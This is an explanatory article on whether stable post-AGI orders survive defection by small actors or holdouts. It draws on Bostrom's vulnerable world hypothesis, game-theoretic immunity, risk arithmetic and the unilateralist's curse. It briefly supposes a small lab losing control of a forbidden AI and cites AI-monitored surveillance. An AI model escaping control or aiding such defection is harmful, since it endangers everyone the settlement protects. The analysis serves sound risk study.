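# Small-actor and holdout defection in otherwise stable post-AGI scenarios

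## What counts as a small-actor or holdout defection?

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe a future in which the world has survived the arrival of very capable machines and settled into a lasting order. In some versions the major powers have signed a treaty, in others one government runs everything, and in others rivals hold each other in check. Small-actor and holdout defection is the problem of whether such an order survives when someone with a tiny share of the world's power, or someone who never joined, breaks its rules. The defector might be a rogue developer, a sect, a breakaway region or one person working alone.

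Suppose the great powers have agreed to build no AI stronger than the ones they already run. Inspectors check the big data centres. Each government would lose more from a broken treaty than it could gain by cheating, so none of them cheats. But a laboratory of forty people, too small for anyone to inspect, has obtained a copy of one of the permitted systems. Its founders believe that a stronger version would end most disease and that people die needlessly every year the treaty stays in force, so they spend a winter improving their copy. The new system might do what they hoped, or they might lose control of it. In either case, an AI that the treaty forbids now exists, even though every signatory complied.

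### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at or above human level. Superintelligence is more capable still. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle the technology, defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

Developers train such systems by feeding a program enormous amounts of data while it adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. Running the trained model means giving it questions or tasks while the weights stay fixed. Both steps use compute, the processing power measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, says the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations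 in 2025. Running one copy of a trained model takes far less compute. This gap matters for small actors because anyone who holds the weights can use and alter the model without having paid to train it.

A post-AGI scenario is a description of the world after AGI, detailed enough for readers to find flaws in it. It need not be a forecast. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use four scenarios to organise about 400 research questions, and complain that earlier scenarios are often vague. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin attaches a short story to each danger so that readers have the same thing in mind, then scores the dangers by what he admits is initial intuition. Writing a scenario is useful because the writer has to fill in the steps, including what happens to the forty-person laboratory.

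A scenario's settlement is the lasting order it depicts. A small actor is an individual, group or organisation with a tiny share of the world's resources. A holdout is a state, firm or community that never joins the settlement or does not accept its rules, and it can be big enough to have an army. Hendrycks and colleagues class both terrorist groups and "small pariah states" as rogue actors. Defection means acting against the settlement's rules, openly or in secret. A holdout that lives quietly under its own laws may have broken no promise. Whether staying out counts as defection depends on whether the settlement claims authority over everyone or only over those who signed.

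### Two senses of "stable"

In these scenarios, a "stable" order usually means one in which no major power gains by defecting, but it could also mean one that no minor actor can wreck. The table below distinguishes these meanings, using invented payoffs for two powers, A and B, with A's listed first.

| | No small actor acts | A small actor acts |
|---|---|---|
| Both powers keep the rules | 3, 3 | −10, −10 |
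| A cheats, B keeps the rules | 1, 2 | −10, −10 |
| A keeps the rules, B cheats | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Both cheat | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |

In the left-hand column, a power that cheats gets caught and sabotaged, so it does better by keeping the rules whatever the other power does. Both keeping the rules is therefore a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no single player can do better by changing course. Let p be the probability that some small actor acts. If B keeps the rules, A expects 3 − 13p from keeping them too and 1 − 11p from cheating. Keeping the rules is better by 2(1 − p), which is positive for any p below 1. At p = 0.1 the expected payoffs are 1.7 for keeping the rules and −0.1 for cheating, and at p = 0.5 they are −3.5 and −4.5. The powers therefore still have reason to keep the rules when the expected outcome is disastrous for both, and an analyst who checked only their incentives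 would miss the problem.

The table understates what governments can do, because it treats p as outside their control. Real powers could spend money and effort to lower p, but this would require measures beyond the bargain between them.

Game theorists have exact names for the distinction. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, calls an arrangement k-resilient if no group of up to k players gains by deviating, and t-immune if no group of up to t deviating players can hurt those who stay. (In ordinary speech, "resilience" is closer to what he calls immunity.) His example is a bargaining table with n parties. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. The arrangement is k-resilient for every k, because no group of any size gains by leaving, but it is not even 1-immune, because a single departure cuts the payoff of everyone who stays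 from 2 to 0.

Immunity is a demanding property because, as *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) explains, the designer doesn't know who the t deviators are or what they will do. A safeguard that depends on guessing what they want does not provide immunity. Halpern also warns that arrangements that are both resilient and immune do not always exist, though some games have them, particularly where the players can rely on a trusted third party.

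The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same split in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about whether some future invention could devastate civilisation by default. He argues that states today cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups within their borders, and that the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Closing one of these gaps leaves the other open. Two governments that both want to strike first could still do so even if each policed its own citizens perfectly, and a perfect treaty between them would not stop a person with a kitchen laboratory.

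Some proposals for great-power stability depend on the small-actor problem already being solved. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because rivals would sabotage the project. They say that it works only if destabilising AI stays in the hands of rational actors, and that it loses value if extremists acquire large stocks of chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the standoff may not hold even among the great powers, because AI projects could use their own AI workers to fix security flaws until sabotage by hacking stops working. Missile strikes would then be the only credible threat left, which would make the standoff far more dangerous. The small-actor question remains even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the great powers.

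It has also been studied less. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that research on advanced AI and war has been almost exclusively about confrontation between great powers.

### Why people defect

Malice gets most of the attention. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The reasons he lists for mass destruction include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and a wish to see what would happen, though the last is hardly malice. Deterrence threatens a potential attacker with something worse than not attacking, so it doesn't work on a person who already accepts death. Bostrom points out that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every culprit were certain to get caught.

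The number of such people depends on what one assumes they want. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a world where everyone has a doomsday button within reach and asks who would press it. Anyone who did would have to be willing to die and want every other human dead, which rules out most states and political terrorists, including North Korea and al-Qaeda. Torres's short list of remaining candidates includes lone individuals with private grudges, like those who carry out school shootings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) adds fanatics who think the world must end in order to be saved, and possible future ecoterrorists who see human extinction as the way to save the biosphere.

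A test that counts only people who want extinction is very strict, however. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates aims from motives and distinguishes four aims, which are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Any of these would end a settlement. Torres grants that someone who wanted only to cripple civilisation need not be suicidal or murderous, so the doomsday-button test misses some of the people who could threaten a settlement.

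Error is probably a more common source of trouble than malice. Torres thinks that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would cause one on purpose. Some of them are careless, while others, like the founders of the forty-person laboratory, have thought hard and reached the wrong answer. Bostrom imagines a government banning a dangerous branch of physics, and a scientist publishing the secret because he thinks the ban is useless or the benefits of publication outweigh the risks. Such a person will pass background checks designed to detect hatred, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects future generations to thank him. People like this also drive the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone and the one with the most mistaken judgement determines what happens.

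Ambitious defectors want money, power or status, and ordinary penalties deter most of them. Penalties are less likely to deter a developer who believes that superintelligence would put its owner beyond anyone's reach, because that developer expects punishment only if the attempt fails. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same incentive for states, as a "strategic monopoly" on power. It is uncertain whether a small firm could ever get that far, but a firm that wrongly thinks it could can still do damage by trying.

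Some defectors are dissenters, who regard the settlement as illegitimate or do not want to live under it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI is creating the conditions for political violence by reordering work, institutions and personal life, whether or not violent people use AI themselves. It emphasizes harmful decisions for which no identifiable human is answerable, and it predicts that some of the violence will come from types of people whom counterterrorism agencies do not currently watch. Most dissent will presumably end in argument or departure. But unlike most of the other motives, dissent may grow under heavier policing. One of Martin's paths to totalitarianism is a surveillance system that was truly necessary against rogue actors and then spread to other uses.

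### What defectors do

Motive determines which threats and appeals might work on a person. The act determines which physical and technical barriers stand in the way.

| Act | Example | What it can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking | Releasing an engineered pathogen; disabling a power grid | Deterrence, if the attacker accepts death or stays anonymous; control of materials, if the ingredients are everywhere |
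| Building a forbidden AI | A hidden training run | Refusal by existing AI systems, if the builder can manage without their help; inspections that cover only declared sites |
| Spreading capability | Publishing a model's weights or a weapon recipe | Punishment, which arrives after others have made copies |
| Leaving | A community or state that withdraws or never joins | Treaty duties, and inspections that need the host's consent |

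Any motive can lead to nearly any act. A dissenter may publish model weights on principle, and an extortionist may build a weapon he hopes never to use. Leaving differs from the other acts because it may harm nobody. The remaining members worry that they won't be able to see what the leavers do next.

Anonymity lets even a rational, self-interested attacker evade deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI assistance to make cyberattacks harder to trace. Rather than rely on rogue actors' intent, they propose restricting what those actors can do by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into the AI systems themselves.

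Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula in which the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism equals attempt rate times success rate times severity. Deterrence reduces the attempt rate, control of chips and weights mostly reduces the success rate, and vaccines or well-patched software reduce severity. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, while the physical difficulty of carrying out an attack limits any rise in severity. These judgements cover the direction of each change but not its size, and all of them assume that small actors get access to capable systems.

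### Four kinds of settlement

How much a defector matters depends on the order they defect from. Four kinds of order cover most published futures. Barnett and Scher's scenarios roughly correspond to these four, though the scenarios describe how governments might respond on the way to advanced AI more than the world that follows.

Under a single controlling authority, one government, organisation or AI system holds decisive power and makes rules for everyone. In Barnett and Scher's US National Project scenario, the US government aims for this position by racing ahead and taking unilateral control of AI development worldwide. In a treaty among powers, several states agree on limits and check one another, as in the international halt that Barnett and Scher favour. Such a treaty has to address both states that don't join and members that cheat.

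A balance of many AI-equipped actors has no central ruler, and each actor holds back because others could block or hurt it. Barnett and Scher's version, called Threat of Sabotage, involves only states. It requires a precise level of security around AI projects, which must keep out non-state thieves but still let rival governments observe the projects and interfere with them.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low in all three of these scenarios. These ratings are their own judgement and depend on the controls working. They rate the risk as high only in Light-Touch, their name for continued private development with little regulation.

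Light-Touch is the nearest match to a loose order that relies on resilience, with few prohibitions and a plan to survive the attacks that get through. Its supporters want heavy investment in defensive technology. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) gives a precise version of what such an order needs, a weaker form of immunity in which deviators can harm the other players by no more than a fixed amount r. A loose order can withstand a great many defectors if r is a brief disruption to one city, but it may not survive even one if r is a pandemic.

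## When does cheap destructive power endanger a whole civilisation?

A settlement can survive some crime, but its ability to survive one determined person depends on how much damage that person can do. That amount may change quickly if AI speeds up science. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is an attempt to work out in advance when the damage becomes too great to survive.

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are ones that do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck. They cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

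### Easy nukes

Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, in which Szilard realises that year that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass.

Szilard tries secrecy first. He needs his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject, but he can't persuade many of them without saying why, and saying why spreads the secret. Physics is heading towards the same idea anyway, and an inventive student could soon find it. So he and Einstein go to President Roosevelt, as they did in fact. Suppose that Roosevelt manages to ban nuclear physics. Universities close their physics departments, and the expelled students wonder what was so dangerous. Some of them work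 it out, and a few tell their friends to impress them. Spies take the idea abroad, where other scientists are already finding it independently.

In Bostrom's optimistic version, the government then tries to remove the ingredients. Civilisation needs metal, so the government bans glass and seizes batteries, but broken panes lie everywhere and some people have hidden their batteries. Bombers still destroy many cities, and the survivors abandon the rest and live without electricity or glass. They live under informants and police raids, and anyone caught with the wrong materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until society is too broken to make another bomb, and the danger returns whenever people relearn how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

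Governments rely on secrecy and control of materials to limit the spread of real nuclear weapons, and these measures have worked fairly well. Only nine states have the weapons, and Bostrom knows of no non-state group believed to have had one. The thought experiment changes one fact about physics but leaves human nature and government as they were, and under those conditions the same measures fail.

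### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
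2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary as widely as human motives do. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by no more than about 15 per cent, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies, and he thinks even people who distrust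 surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

The "unless" clause is important for post-AGI scenarios because many of them describe worlds that have partly left the default condition. A treaty among powers strengthens global governance but may leave preventive policing as limited as before. The third feature, diverse motivations, is harder to apply if many of the actors are AI systems. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) remarks that "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning for beings very different from humans.

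### Four ways to be vulnerable

Small actors become especially dangerous when there is a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a single use is, the less easy the technology needs to be. If devastation means the death of 15 per cent of a world population of about eight billion, it requires 1.2 billion deaths. A bomb that kills a million people would have to go off about 1,200 times, so a great many people would have to be able to build and use one. A germ could be fairly difficult to make and use if a single success would kill 1.2 billion.

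Bostrom makes the same comparison with a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they can make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, although a rich terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous. He expects civilisation to last only a few years if the team can instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release. In "easy nukes", hundreds of people who each destroyed one city for private reasons would be enough to devastate civilisation, even if they never met or agreed on anything.

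In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, so whoever strikes first destroys the other side's weapons and survives. In Type-2b, a great many actors each do slight damage for private gain, for example by emitting carbon in a world where emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. Type-0 is an unforeseen accident, such as a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Scientists have made errors of this kind on a smaller scale. The 1954 American bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

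The forty-person laboratory that secretly improves its AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. Its founders mean well, so they are not part of the apocalyptic residual. A disaster there wouldn't count as Type-0 either, because Bostrom reserves that type for risks that the key actors would take even if they were properly coordinated, and the treaty powers had coordinated and decided against taking this one. He discusses well-meaning defectors in a note on the unilateralist's curse, so a list of threats to a settlement based on his typology would need them added.

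### Four routes to safety

Bostrom calls a world stabilised when it has moved far enough from the default condition that a vulnerability no longer leads to catastrophe. He considers four ways to prevent such a catastrophe.

One is to restrict technology. He thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic, because it would mean stopping invention nearly everywhere, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours selective restraint, such as discouraging work on laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment easier. He would also speed up protective inventions so that they arrive before the weapons they protect against. These measures could delay the danger, but they cannot remove it if destruction keeps its advantage over protection however far technology advances.

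Another response is to change what people want. This could help where only a few actors hold the dangerous power. If two superpowers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do, they would have little to fear from a first-strike weapon. Laboratories could also screen their staff while a new biological technique still took expert skill. Changing what people want does much less against a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one person from that group or thousands.

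Bostrom thinks only preventive policing and global governance offer general protection. Controlling materials fails when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries, and secrecy fails when someone else rediscovers the idea. Policing could still intercept an attack in both cases, provided that preparing it takes some time and looks different from innocent activity. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that streams video and sound to AI monitors. Global governance deals with states themselves, which policing can't reach.

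Some vulnerabilities need both preventive policing and global governance. If one release of a germ could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone else exposed. There could be only hours or days of warning, so Bostrom thinks the capacity to intercept an attack would have to exist before the technology is discovered. He claims only that the two measures together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. They would do little about a pure Type-0 accident, since a well-governed world would have approved the experiment that caused it.

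### Does AGI open vulnerabilities or close them?

A vulnerability lasts from the discovery of a dangerous technique until protection becomes affordable or society loses the ability to use the technique. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. A safe first decade therefore does not guarantee a lasting settlement. AGI could help create vulnerabilities or help end them.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin", and argues that superintelligence might quickly uncover recipes that people would have needed centuries to find, or would never have found. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise. Researchers had been working on some of the basic elements out of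 curiosity until many of them jointly published a warning and gave the work up. They were a small expert community, and it is less clear that the same restraint would hold if the work no longer needed experts.

AGI might also create Type-2a vulnerabilities among the great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible superweapons, including a cyberweapon that could destroy a state's critical infrastructure all at once, and suggest some might erode nuclear deterrence. Leaders who expect a rival to get such a weapon first may attack early. Bostrom gives the race to superintelligence as a real-world case of this type, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

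The same research could also produce protection. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects advanced AI to bring both new weapons of mass destruction and defences against them. A perfect missile shield would protect against a rogue with one missile, but it would also let its owner strike other powers without fear of retaliation. The same school expects the leading superpower to neutralise its rivals easily and then maintain a world order that no one can challenge. This could satisfy part of Bostrom's requirement because, under his hypothesis, one superpower able to impose a safety scheme on everyone in an emergency would count as adequate global governance.

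The third possibility is that AGI opens vulnerabilities first and closes them later. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the main reason to expect this: research can uncover threats faster than institutions can build society-wide defences. He compares the problem to fire, which societies manage through measures such as better materials, building codes and detection rather than by making matches safe. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. In biology the delay could be long even for methodical planners, because a pathogen's design can spread as a computer file, while air filters and vaccines have to reach everybody.

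Much then depends on how long the gap lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that each year in the gap carries a 2 per cent chance of devastation. Civilisation would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through five years, a 36 per cent chance of getting through fifty, and about a one in 24,000 chance of getting through five hundred. Emergency policing might carry a settlement across a short gap and then end. If effective defences never arrive, the emergency measures become permanent. Anyone proposing a scenario in which the order is both lasting and loose therefore has to explain why the yearly risk would fall close to zero without such measures.

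### Is the danger actually growing?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog reply to the working paper, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with germs, bombs or hacking. Many people in technology believe they are, and this belief makes the hypothesis feel urgent, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

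This is a good objection to the claim that history already shows the danger rising, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, which concerns a discovery that would break the trend. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as ordinary electricity. A modern American bomb costs even less, about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. Individuals lack nuclear weapons because fissile material is hard to get, not because the energy is expensive. A cheap way to make that material would not show up on Sandberg's chart until someone had found it. A commenter on Hanson's post also points out that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

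The record of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, partly supports both sides. By Nielsen's account, it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific training, and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. Its attacks killed dozens of people. As Hanson would expect, intent, money and education were not enough to endanger a civilisation. Nielsen worries that AI will supply the missing competence, and in his 2026 essay he judges that bioengineering has already put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors. He may well be right, but he does not provide the data series that Hanson asked for.

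### Could the remedy do more harm?

Hanson also objects to the proposed solution of stronger governance. He fears that reasoning from unlikely, extreme scenarios will make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every extreme scenario that supports more governance, someone can construct one that supports less. He complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance without looking equally hard for new drawbacks.

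Bostrom acknowledges drawbacks, including that strong surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He declines to weigh these drawbacks, and says that his argument gives one reason for stronger policing and governance, which other reasons may outweigh. Citing him as having shown that the world needs total surveillance therefore overstates his claim.

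Some critics argue that the remedy could raise the risk it is meant to lower. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that a global surveillance state might fail to reduce existential risk and might increase it, whereas broad and fast technological progress can lower the chance of drawing a black ball. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who want civilisation destroyed. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel can't show how common such reactions are, but anyone designing a settlement should still consider the possibility, because Bostrom mostly treats the apocalyptic residual as a given, and a police force that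 creates new enemies would have to keep growing. Bostrom concedes in a note that either remedy could, in theory, increase total vulnerability.

### Can anyone see a black ball coming?

Ćirković thinks that Bostrom's urn metaphor wrongly treats invention as a random draw, and that this leads Bostrom to neglect the best response. Because every technology grows out of neighbouring ones through steps that engineers can explain, researchers could map the possible technologies and how they depend on one another, find the dangerous branches, and avoid them. A rough map may be enough, just as a mechanic who roughly understands an engine can find a fault without checking thousands of parts one by one.

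Bostrom anticipated some of this, suggesting that the balls in his urn of inventions could have textures that hint at their colour, and that some could be tied together so that one invention drags out others. It is harder to say how well anyone could map the dangers in advance. Nobody has seen a civilisation end this way, so there are no past cases to learn from, as a mechanic learns from thousands of broken cars. Castle Bravo's designers misjudged even a bomb they had built themselves. Nielsen imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand beneath an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where ordinary fires go out and the inhabitants barely know what fire is. A little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand and burn everything. The inhabitants would not suspect this until they knew a lot of chemistry, and by then starting the fire would be trivial. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks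 of the chemistry.

He also doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it covers every technology that people might ever reach. In *Which Future?* he asks how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether the hypothesis is true. The answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but not extinction, and by 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's survival at vast expense. He adds that people will never invent most of the possible technologies, so the ones they reach depend partly on their institutions. That gives Ćirković's proposal some support, because a civilisation that can influence which technologies it reaches could use a map of the possibilities.

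Someone looking for weapons could also use the map. Nielsen argues that people can search for weapons deliberately, as they do for other inventions, so an easy catastrophe could exist even though none has happened by chance. Chance covers almost none of the possibilities, while a person who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. A good map of black balls would save that person most of the work, so a settlement that made one would have to guard it about as closely as the weapons themselves.

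## How does the danger grow with the number of people who can act?

Suppose instructions for building a devastating weapon leak. Nearly everyone able to build it will choose not to, but the settlement holds only if all of them make that choice. The danger therefore depends on both how many people can act and how likely each of them is to do so.

### At least one

If N people can act, and each does so in a given year with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that none of them acts that year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

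If p is one in a million, an illustrative figure, the chance that someone acts in a given year is about 1 per cent with 10,000 able people and 63 per cent with a million. As long as N × p is small, doubling the number of able people roughly doubles the chance. At larger numbers the chance grows more slowly, because several acts can fall in the same year. A million people would produce an average of one act a year, but some years would have two or three and 37 per cent of years would have none.

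Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat can deter. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them makes one attempt, keeping the chance of any success below 1 per cent requires a success rate below about 1.3 per million attempts. A safeguard that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would still let about eight through.

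Bostrom did not base his figure on a count, and it covers people who would destroy a city. Presumably fewer would kill everyone. If only one in a hundred of the 8,000 wanted that, the limit for those 80 would be about one success in 8,000 attempts, which is a hundred times easier to meet but still very demanding.

### From yearly risk to lifespan

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same reasoning to estimate how long a technologically advanced civilisation lasts. He wants the number for Drake's equation, which estimates how many alien civilisations are communicating. He worries that biotechnology may give thousands or millions of people the power to end civilisation, which very few have had until now.

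In Sotos's model, E people or groups can each end civilisation, and each does so with probability P in any year. Civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), so its median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If P is again one in a million, purely for illustration, the median is about 7,000 years with 100 such people or groups, about 70 years with 10,000, and about eight months with a million.

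A settlement with widespread access can last a long time only if the average able person is far less dangerous than this. For a settlement with a million able people to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, P would have to be about one in ten billion.

The formula's main weakness as a forecast is that it holds E and P fixed. Cheaper tools would raise E, while policing and better defences would lower P. The long-run result depends heavily on whether the total risk rises or falls. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and civilisation has about an 82 per cent chance of never suffering the disaster.

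### The record of would-be mass killers

Nobody has measured p, and the evidence about it is thin. The standard example is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring many more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, retells the case in an essay covered by Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI*. According to Bostrom, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Neither group came close to killing 15 per cent of the world's population.

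Working scientists tend to find the record of past misuse reassuring. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 academic institutes. Most participants rated the risk of biological misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had been available for years and that only one large-scale misuse of research had occurred, the anthrax letters of 2001.

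But a clean record among few people is weak evidence about what would happen among many. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 people had the ability to cause a catastrophe throughout the past twenty years, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. There would be a 55 per cent chance that none of them ever tried, so a clean record would be unsurprising. If a million people had the ability, the same rate would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one attempt each year.

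The rate would probably change too. People who can do dangerous biology today have spent years in training, where colleagues see them daily and few violently disturbed people are likely to last. Amodei, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), grants that many terrorists are relatively well educated, but he thinks that most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI help. If he is right, wider access raises both N and the average p. Suppose 10,000 specialists each have a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of acting, and AI then extends the ability to a million people with an average chance of one in a million. The number of able people grows a hundredfold, but the expected number of acts grows a thousandfold, and the yearly chance of at least one rises from 0.1 per cent to 63 per cent.

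AI might also change what people want to do. Mother Jones (2026) reports that several specialists in threat assessment, whose job is to spot attackers before they strike, consider chatbots uniquely capable of speeding up violent thinking as well as planning. It quotes one view that getting technical information from a chatbot gives would-be attackers "a feeling of power". OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm. The specialists are drawing on professional experience and don't give a rate, so we can't tell from their warnings how much p would rise.

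### The unilateralist's curse

Everyone counted so far wants to do harm. The founders of the forty-person laboratory do not, but they can still be wrong.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain action alone, but none of them knows its true value, V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of everyone else's. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

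Suppose the action is harmful, with V at −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person then acts by mistake whenever their error is larger than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. By the at-least-one formula, the chance that someone acts is 58 per cent in a group of five and 97 per cent in a group of twenty. The table compares these invented numbers with the earlier ones for malice.

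| Able actors | Malice: each has a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a year | Error: each has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging one decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.0005% | 58% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

Four well-meaning people are enough for an even chance that someone acts, compared with nearly 700,000 people in the malice column. A settlement could therefore restrict a dangerous capability to twenty laboratories and screen out every violent person in them, and one of the laboratories might still build a forbidden system.

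The group takes the harmful action because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if its average estimate is excellent. As a group grows, the average gets closer to the truth while the highest estimate drifts further above it. This happens even though no one in the model is selfish or biased. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates the prize wins and pays too much. This problem doesn't prevent good actions. If V were +1, at least one of five people would almost certainly take the action, which is the right result.

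The strength of the effect depends on how bad the action is compared with the size of people's errors. If the errors in the example are half as large, the chance for twenty actors falls from 97 to 37 per cent. If the errors stay the same but the action is three times as harmful, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The curse is therefore worst for actions whose harm is debatable, such as building a stronger AI that might end most disease, rather than for plainly harmful ones such as releasing a plague.

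Bostrom and colleagues give historical examples. In 1859 the wealthy landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm and to remind him of home. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb works and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Only four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had kept it. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine was wrong.

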